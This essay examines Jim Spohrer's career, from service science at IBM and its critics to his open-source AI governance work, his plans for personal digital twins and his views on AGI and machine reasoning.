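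The customer could instead buy the same machine and take it home. The table applies three definitions of service that Spohrer and Maglio discussed: their own shorthand, "pay for performance"; the economist Peter Hill's, in which one party changes the condition of another person or their property; and the one from service-dominant logic.

| Case | Pay for performance | Hill's definition | Service-dominant logic |
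|---|---|---|---|
| IT company runs the hospital's computers | Service | Service | Service |
| Customer uses a launderette | Service, if the machine's work counts as the owner's | Service, on the same condition | Service |
| Customer buys the machine | Sale of a good | Sale of a good | Service, delivered through a good |

The launderette is easy to classify under service-dominant logic because the approach no longer separates services from goods, but almost every economic activity then counts as service. In 2023 Spohrer extended "another" in the definition of service to include one's own future self, so doing laundry at home for tomorrow might count too.

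Spohrer and Maglio were more interested in how work becomes self-service. Their example was telephone technical support. At first, the engineers who built a product answer the calls. As demand grows, the company gives less specialised staff a database of common questions, then hires a firm in another country to take the calls, and finally lets customers use a website or an automated voice system. At each step, managers have to ask whether the change is worth making, whether the technology exists, whether they have the authority and whether it is a priority.

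This is a sensible checklist, but it doesn't predict when a company will move from one step to the next. Spohrer and Maglio challenged service scientists to develop a mathematical model of the process.

### Maglio, university programs and T-shaped professionals

Maglio, who had suggested the group, wrote many of the field's most cited papers with Spohrer. They also edited the *Handbook of Service Science*, first published in 2010. In an interview with Jamie Eckle, Maglio described service science, management and engineering (SSME), IBM's longer name for the field, as an approach to research, an idea for a discipline and "a specific call to action". He later moved to the University of California, Merced. By October 2013 he was leading a workshop there, funded by the National Science Foundation, to plan research on service innovation. Spohrer was one of its two co-investigators and also lectured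 regularly on Merced's service science course.

In 2009 Spohrer left the research group to direct IBM's university programs worldwide, working with more than fifty regional managers. IBM gave research awards, helped lecturers with teaching materials and encouraged universities to use its cloud platform. He also applied service science to universities and cities, which must provide many services to the same people at once.

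Spohrer's main educational idea was the T-shaped professional, a term he did not coin. It describes someone with deep knowledge of one field (the upright of the T) and enough knowledge of others to work across them (the bar). For example, a software engineer at a hospital would need to understand enough about nursing and budgets to see why a technically sound system might fail. Spohrer wanted students to learn this through real projects in mixed teams, similar to the realistic problems he and Don Norman had recommended for learners in 1996.

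In *Service Science, Management, and Engineering (SSME)* (Spohrer, 2007), he told a National Academies committee that industry wanted graduates with both depth and breadth. His evidence was an informal email survey of IBM colleagues, which is a reasonable way to find out what IBM managers wanted but a poor basis for conclusions about employers in general. It also can't show that these "T-shaped" graduates do better work.

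### Evidence of influence

Most of the figures on the field's influence come from Spohrer or from biographies that repeat his claims. The Brock Institute's *James C. Spohrer*, for example, credits the research group with a tenfold return on investment.

| Figure | Who supplies it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 universities | Spohrer | Universities with related programmes and some support from IBM |
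| More than 500 courses and degree programmes | Spohrer and Motahari-Nezhad | Courses and programmes, so one university can count several times |
| More than $500 million in impact on $40 million invested | Spohrer | The research group's work for IBM |
| About $1 billion in government funding | Spohrer and Motahari-Nezhad | An estimate for service research and innovation |
| About 1,600 citations | Spohrer, from Google Scholar | *Steps toward a science of service systems*, by December 2020 |

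IBM's support could be money for a lecturer, teaching tools or a guest lecture, so the 500 universities did not necessarily have a department or even a degree in service science. An earlier count was much smaller. In March 2007, The New York Times reported that more than three dozen universities had added courses, as quoted in the blog post *Service Science* (2007).

The claimed financial impact works out to $12.50 for every dollar invested, close to the tenfold return given elsewhere. Spohrer linked the claim to awards from IBM's own research division. "Impact" could mean sales, savings or profit, and some of the benefit might have come without the research. The figure is good evidence that IBM valued the group but much weaker evidence of what the group earned.

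The citation counts are easier to check. In the same dossier, Spohrer listed about 1,550 citations for *Fundamentals of service science*, a 2008 article with Maglio, and about 1,410 for the manifesto with Chesbrough. These high counts show that many researchers found the papers worth discussing, but they don't measure how many used the definitions to discover anything.

In section 1005 of the *America COMPETES Act* (2007), the U.S. Congress declared that the federal government should "better understand and respond strategically to" service science. It told the White House science office to arrange a National Academy of Sciences study within a year on how the government should support the field. The act defines service science as courses, training and research programmes that combine several disciplines to help organisations create value for "customers and shareholders", which describes an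 educational programme more than a body of knowledge.

The provision, section 1005, gave the field official recognition but authorised no money for it, whereas section 1002 of the same act authorised $1 million for a different study. Even an authorised sum would not have guaranteed funding, because Congress had to decide separately whether to fund new programmes under the act, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *America COMPETES Act*.

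### Is it a science, and whose?

Service science met with doubt early on. *Services Science* (2006), a newsletter item, summarised an article by the New York Times journalist Steve Lohr, who reported that scientists and engineers tended to regard business-school teaching as "a mushy combination of anecdotes, success stories and platitudes". Defenders replied that academics had once mocked computer science too. Chesbrough added that universities had a duty to help improve economic performance in services, which is a good reason to study them but doesn't show that the result will be a science.

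Steven Alter, an information systems researcher at the University of San Francisco, made more specific criticisms. In *Service System Fundamentals* (2008), he complained that researchers had not explained the concept of a service system well. He preferred to start from work systems, in which people or machines do work to produce something for customers. *Making a Science of Service Systems Practical* argued that a definition should be understandable and teachable and should avoid unnecessary assumptions. One such assumption is that customers always help to produce a service. In *Challenges for Service Science* (2012), Alter treated their help as optional. A launderette customer does most of the work, for instance, while someone who pays for a window cleaner may do almost none.

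A defender of service-dominant logic could answer that the window cleaner's customer still co-creates value by enjoying the view. But then every use of anything would confirm the principle, which makes it very hard to test. Alter's approach seems better for analysing a particular business, while Spohrer's is more useful for getting people from different disciplines to discuss the same problem, which was a large part of what he wanted.

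In 2008 Spohrer and Maglio asked whether the service sector might be "too broad and diverse" to study scientifically. In 2023, when the field was about twenty years old, Spohrer said the community still had to make service science "a less nebulous topic" for industry, universities and government.

Another complaint is that service science put a new label on existing work. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Services Science*, Arizona State University had opened a centre for service research about twenty years before Spohrer spoke there in 2005 and called the new field "probably as big as computer science". *At Your Service*, from the University of California research centre CITRIS, describes Berkeley staff searching other departments' courses for material on services to use in a new course. IBM's own curriculum guide recommended existing textbooks in marketing, operations and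 engineering.

Spohrer replies that he always meant to integrate these disciplines, not replace them. That answers the charge of taking credit for other people's work, but leaves open whether the combination has produced results that the separate disciplines could not. The IBM tools are the most concrete successes, but they look like good software and data analysis, which IBM might have built under another name.

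IBM was open about its commercial interest in service science. In its policy paper *Services Science* (2004), the company asked governments to fund research on business services and support a new discipline. Spohrer later wrote that the educational effort was meant to grow the world's economies "(and IBM service revenue!)". A commercial motive can affect which questions researchers ask, though it does not make a theory wrong, and computer science survived IBM's early support. Alter (2011), in an earlier *Challenges for Service Science*, raised the trade-offs between people with conflicting interests. Talk of mutual value makes it easy to overlook that when the hospital outsources its computers, a deal that pleases managers at both organisations may leave the technicians worse off.

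IBM's commitment also changed with its business. In 2008 it launched its Smarter Planet campaign and began to say "smarter systems" instead of "service systems". Spohrer and Motahari-Nezhad thought this wise, because calling a factory or farm a service system "seems like misuse of the term service" to most people. IBM still named SSME one of its hundred Icons of Progress in 2011. But in the reorganisation of 2014 and 2015 it broke up the Almaden group and moved the researchers to teams working on cloud services, industry products and AI.

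The field continued after the group ended. INFORMS, the American operations research society, publishes a journal called *Service Science*, and the *Handbook* has a second volume. The November 2025 edition of SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, still listed a 2011 talk by Spohrer as a primary reference in its *Service Science* entry. Yet service science has not become a standard university department. By comparison, Purdue University opened a computer science department in 1962, only sixteen years after the Columbia course that Chesbrough and Spohrer took as their precedent. Much of the work on services is now done under other names. *The Continuing Evolution of Service Science*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, points to data science, cloud computing and design thinking as areas where services had become central.

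## Open-source AI, retirement and his views on AI since 2017

In 2017 Spohrer moved from university programs to IBM's open-source AI work, as director of the Cognitive OpenTech group. The group's task was to build a community of developers around open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change, and the group included IBM's Center for Open-source Data and AI Technologies, according to the LF AI Foundation (2020). In a column for an online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Spohrer invited articles on promising projects, how their communities worked, and whether open-source activity could help measure progress in AI.

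Like his Educational Object Economy at Apple, the plan depended on people improving each other's programs. Few teachers could adapt a Java program, but this time most contributors were programmers, and their employers wanted the results.

### What the foundation and ONNX decide

Competitors are reluctant to depend on open-source code when one company controls every change to it. One remedy is for the company to hand the project to a neutral foundation. The LF AI Foundation, now LF AI & Data, hosts AI projects within the Linux Foundation. IBM joined as a general member in August 2019 (LF AI Foundation, 2019). Spohrer became chair of the foundation's Technical Advisory Council after a vote that ended on 4 May 2020.

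LF AI & Data's Technical Advisory Council coordinates the foundation's projects, recommends which should get resources first, and maintains the rules for admitting and promoting them. Changes to those rules also need the governing board's approval. The foundation's lifecycle document lists four project stages: sandbox, incubation, graduation and archive. According to *Technical Advisory Council (TAC)*, the chair sets the agenda, runs the meetings and represents the council on the governing board. Each representative has one vote, so the chair cannot admit a project alone. Premier members and certain projects have a vote, but general membership does not come with one. The LF AI & Data election record lists Spohrer under the ONNX project.

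ONNX is a shared file format for AI models. Developers often want to train a model with one set of tools and run it with another, perhaps on different hardware. Connecting five training tools directly to six systems for running models takes 30 converters. With a shared format, each tool or system needs only one converter, so 11 are enough. The format describes a model as a graph of standard operations, such as multiplying two matrices. But everyone has to agree on what the operations mean, and a new kind of model may need an operation that the standard lacks.

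Spohrer served on the ONNX steering committee from June 2020 to May 2021, alongside members from Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia and Amazon. The committee sets the project's goals and rules and charters the special interest groups that maintain the code, according to an ONNX project update. The committee reported that nearly 200 people from 100 organisations attended a community meeting in April 2020, which suggests that many companies already cared about the format before he joined.

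### IBM's tools for trustworthy AI

On 18 June 2020, about six weeks after Spohrer's election, the council voted to host three IBM toolkits. They had formally moved by September, according to the LF AI Foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020).

- **AI Fairness 360** measures bias in data and models and tries to reduce it. Moore, Raghavan and Mojsilovic, writing for IBM, counted about 70 measures and 11 algorithms for reducing bias.
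- **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** tests defences against four kinds of attack: altering an input to fool a model (evasion), corrupting its training data (poisoning), copying it through repeated queries (extraction), and working out private facts about its training data (inference).
- **AI Explainability 360** offers several ways to explain a model's output, with an example that shows what different users might need.

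Having 70 measures of bias is useful, but someone has to choose among them. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly makes no errors, so a measure based on errors shows no bias. But the model approves the second group at 0.6 times the rate of the first, so a measure based on approval rates shows a large one. A toolkit can show the lender this conflict but cannot resolve it. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that technology was "only one part of the equation" and invited contributions from social science and policy.

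Spohrer chaired the council during the transfer, but neither announcement credits him with building the toolkits. His contribution is clearer in the effort to get companies to share control of such projects. In January 2022, after his term, the council's agenda included the graduation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so at least one toolkit kept developing under the foundation.

### Retirement, ISSIP and a book on service and AI

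Spohrer retired from IBM in July 2021. The foundation's board had already extended all elected terms to the end of that year, and in November the council elected Nancy Rausch of the software company SAS as its next chair. Spohrer still appears as ONNX's alternate representative on a later LF AI & Data list.

Much of his unpaid work since then has been for ISSIP, which he co-founded in 2012. It aims to bring together people from companies and universities who work on improving services, and to encourage T-shaped skills. Ammar Rayes was its founding president. Officers normally serve a year as vice president, a year as president and a year running nominations. ISSIP estimates that the vice president works two to three hours a week in the role. The president reports to the board twice a year in meetings open to all members. Spohrer has been on the board from the start and at one time was also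 acting secretary and treasurer, according to CogWorld's *Jim Spohrer*.

He also helps with ISSIP's student projects. In one, students at San José State University used generative AI to make web pages about historic service innovations, from the internal combustion engine to social media. They also wrote ISSIP's volunteers a guide to the tools.

By February 2023 he was on the board of ServCollab, a non-profit founded by the service researcher Ray Fisk. He was also a senior fellow of the University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), which has the same theme as his university programs at IBM.

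Spohrer wrote *Service in the AI Era* (2022) with Paul Maglio, Stephen Vargo and Markus Warg, a professor in Germany who had developed a way of organising businesses around service. They set out what service science might contribute to AI and argued that improving service depends on better models of four kinds: scientific models of the world, the mental models people use when they deal with each other, the models built into an organisation's structure, and the models inside AI systems.

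The book's formula for using AI is "X+AI", where X can be any person or organisation. Spohrer and colleagues pointed out that customers will have AI too, although businesses usually think about giving it to their employees. They also noted that a tool made for employees may eventually become self-service. For instance, customers who used to call a technician could use the technician's diagnostic assistant themselves. Spohrer and colleagues also asked whether AI would be like a bicycle, which strengthens the muscles used in walking, or like a car, which lets them weaken.

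This is a good question to ask about any tool, but the formula does not help much to answer it. A customer with an AI system may get a better deal from a company, or the company may dismiss its support staff and leave the customer to do the work the staff used to do. Spohrer and colleagues recognised that AI could concentrate wealth and that online platforms could exploit people. Their remedy is for "responsible actors" to invest wisely, which leaves open what happens when acting responsibly is less profitable.

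### From tool to mediator

The book came out shortly before ChatGPT. Spohrer took up the new systems quickly, though he usually called them "impressive but imperfect". By late 2023 he was using Google's Bard to write routine Python functions and comparing the answers of several chatbots to find errors. He demonstrated ChatGPT to a men's club at a retirement home, where the average age was in the mid-80s, by having it outline the books, operas and business plans that members had never got around to. For companies, he proposed three rules: never upload confidential data, never trust a result without checking it against an authoritative source, and always disclose that AI helped.

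All of these uses are at the lower end of a scale Spohrer has used to describe how AI might develop, from tool to assistant, collaborator, coach and mediator. The example of a student learning to program shows how much more a system would have to model at each step.

| Role | What it does for the student | What it has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Runs the program and reports errors | The task |
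| Assistant | Writes a function on request | Also what the student wants now |
| Collaborator | Suggests a different design and shares the work | Also the joint plan and its own limits |
| Coach | Chooses exercises that address a recurring mistake | Also the student's knowledge and how it changes |
| Mediator | Helps the student and a teacher to settle a disputed mark | Also both people's interests and the rules they accept |

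The coach needs a model of the learner, which Spohrer had tried to build at Yale. Today's language models can play any of these roles for a few minutes, so the scale is more useful for judging how well a system does a job than for ranking it. For example, a chatbot may give excellent advice on a dispute without knowing that one party has left out important facts.

### Digital twins of people

Spohrer's most ambitious proposal for AI is the digital twin of a person. In his February 2023 talk, he defined a digital twin as a synchronised, interactive model of something, with information about its present state, history and likely future. Manufacturers use such models for equipment. For example, an aircraft engine's twin receives readings from the engine and can help predict when a part will need attention.

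A twin of a person would need the same kind of connection. A chatbot that imitates someone's writing or an AI clone that copies their face or voice is therefore not yet a twin in Spohrer's sense. He expected the smartphone to become the main sensor for keeping the twin up to date.

His practical reason for wanting a twin, he explained on the ISSIP blog in April 2024, was that he received more requests to write, speak and mentor than he could accept. A twin could take some of them, would not have bad days, and might still be useful to friends after his death. People's twins could also rehearse conversations with each other and bring the best ideas to their owners. He thought language was a bottleneck in solving social problems, like "pushing words at each other through a straw", and that twins could eventually make communication 640 times faster.

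The first part of this case is much stronger than the last. Many people would welcome an instant, roughly correct answer from a busy expert's twin. But if two twins hold a trillion conversations, their owners still have to read the results and decide whether they agree. Spohrer also imagined twins voting on a thousand issues a thousand times a day. That is a million votes a day for each person, or more than eleven a second, so nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them. Even if a twin correctly predicted how its owner would vote, the owner would not have made the decision.

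Spohrer himself raised several objections, the first of which was consent. He cited Olga Loiek, who discovered that someone had cloned her in China, and wrote that about half of the AI legislation then being introduced was aimed at unauthorised clones and deepfakes. His own design has a less obvious version of the problem, because he wanted his twin to contain smaller twins of everyone he knew, and those people might have agreed to talk to him but not to be simulated.

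In the 2023 talk he said that most online platforms were already building models of their users to predict what would interest them, and that this could harm people. He saw this as a reason to build his own twin, since companies would otherwise build one for their own purposes. He preferred open-source tools and worried about someone hijacking the twin. Owning it would give him more control, but a record of a person's sleep, meetings and friendships would still be valuable to a thief.

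The third difficulty is error. Spohrer warned that a twin based on a language model might make false statements that sounded like its owner. This could be worse than an ordinary chatbot's mistake, since listeners would reasonably take the statements as the owner's views. He wanted his twin to identify itself as a twin. That would keep people from mistaking it for him, but they still would not know which answers were wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and was one of Spohrer's professors at MIT, had worried that people were not good at telling the real from the fake. Spohrer guessed that Weizenbaum would have answered "no way" to the idea of a twin.

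Spohrer has called his own trials JimTwin. In late 2023 he was using chat models, including Anthropic's Claude, to research and design the twin. He planned to give it his 100 or so publications, more than 300 presentations and his social media posts. In April 2024 he hoped to have a rudimentary version by the time he turned 70 in 2026, but it is not clear whether he has. The products he recommended to beginners in 2024 could copy a person's appearance or answer questions from a set of documents. Keeping a model up to date with a living person is much harder, and he said he was changing faster than he could model himself.

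### Accountability as a test of intelligence

Spohrer has long expected human-like AI to take decades. On his election in May 2020, he said that AI "will take decades to solve". The 2022 book repeated this and reported opinions ranging from about 2060 to never. He gave his fullest argument in late 2023 in *Reflecting on generative AI*, a post of his answers to students' questions after a lecture for the training organisation EIT Digital.

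A student asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the broad abilities of a person, would exist by 2080. Spohrer thought so, but he rejected definitions based on IQ tests or on comparing a system's skills with those of a human population. He called these "lower bar" definitions. His own requirements were roughly these:

1. An AGI needs memories of its own experiences, since people's identities rest on such memories.
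2. It has to take responsibility for the consequences of what it does.
3. Society has to give it a legal footing, as it did for the limited liability company.

The last two requirements follow from a distinction he drew between cognitive systems and service systems. A dog is a cognitive system because it can learn and cooperate, but people, businesses and nations are also service systems because they have rights and responsibilities. "Intelligence without accountability is not true intelligence," he wrote. He expected AGI in this sense no earlier than 2035 to 2040, and perhaps not until 2060 to 2080.

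This definition is flawed because it makes a system's intelligence depend on other people's laws. If one country let an AI system own property and answer for its debts, and a neighbouring country did not, the same system would count as generally intelligent only in the first country, even though its abilities were the same in both. A machine could also outperform people at every kind of work and still not count because no country's laws let it do these things. Anyone who used the definition to decide when to prepare for powerful AI could wait far too long.

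Spohrer could reply that he is describing when society should accept a machine as a full participant, and accountability is clearly relevant to that. But how capable the machine is is a different question, and it seems better to treat the two separately. His forecast is then mostly about institutions, and a high score on a skill test cannot disprove it.

His co-author Vargo has since taken a different approach. In *Service-Dominant Logic in the AI Era*, Vargo, Wieland and Akaka (2026) treat intelligence as emerging from whole service ecosystems and object to viewing it narrowly as a property of computers. On that view, the intelligence of a hospital that uses AI would lie in the arrangement of staff, software and rules, and giving the software its own legal identity would matter less.

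In the same exchange, another student asked whether AI progress could be controlled. Spohrer said he did not think so, but that people are resilient and can recover from disasters. He recommended Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation. His 2021 résumé had already described him as an enthusiast for "rapidly rebuilding from scratch". He also agreed that the concentration of power in a few AI companies could be a problem.

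This seems to conflict with his remark earlier in 2023 that people get the future they invest in. Both can be true if investment can change the direction of progress but nobody can stop it. His appeal to resilience has a more serious limit, because resilience only helps after disasters that leave enough people and knowledge to rebuild, and he gave no reason to think every AI disaster would.

### Mimicry and mathematical proof

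In his late 2023 answers, Spohrer compared language models to a monkey at a typewriter. He thought that predicting the next word was good for creativity but poor for truth, and that AI would need to move to generate-test-and-debug, the design he had used in MARCEL at Yale. He expected mathematics to come first. Once AI could answer all basic mathematical questions correctly, he wrote, it would have a foundation for learning what is true. He considered proofs probably the strongest truths any intelligent being can know.

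In November 2025 he was still sceptical, and described what language models do as "not true reasoning, just mimicry". An earlier result was already hard to reconcile with that view. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reported that the company's AlphaProof system had solved three of that year's six problems, including the hardest. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A defender of the mimicry view could point out that AlphaProof is more than a language model, because it searches through possible steps and learns from those that Lean accepts.

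That reply gives some reason not to treat AlphaProof as a test of chatbots. But the Olympiad sets new problems each year, so the system had no published solutions to copy. It may have recombined techniques from its training, but human mathematicians also build on techniques they have learned, and people don't usually call it mimicry when they solve a new problem that way.

Spohrer's earlier prediction about design looks more accurate than his later verdict on reasoning. A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, so a system that uses one can draft an argument, test it and repair it, much as MARCEL's simulated student did with a Pascal loop. Writing proofs this way does not give a system the identity or legal responsibility that Spohrer requires of AGI, so his dates for AGI could still be right even if he was wrong about reasoning.
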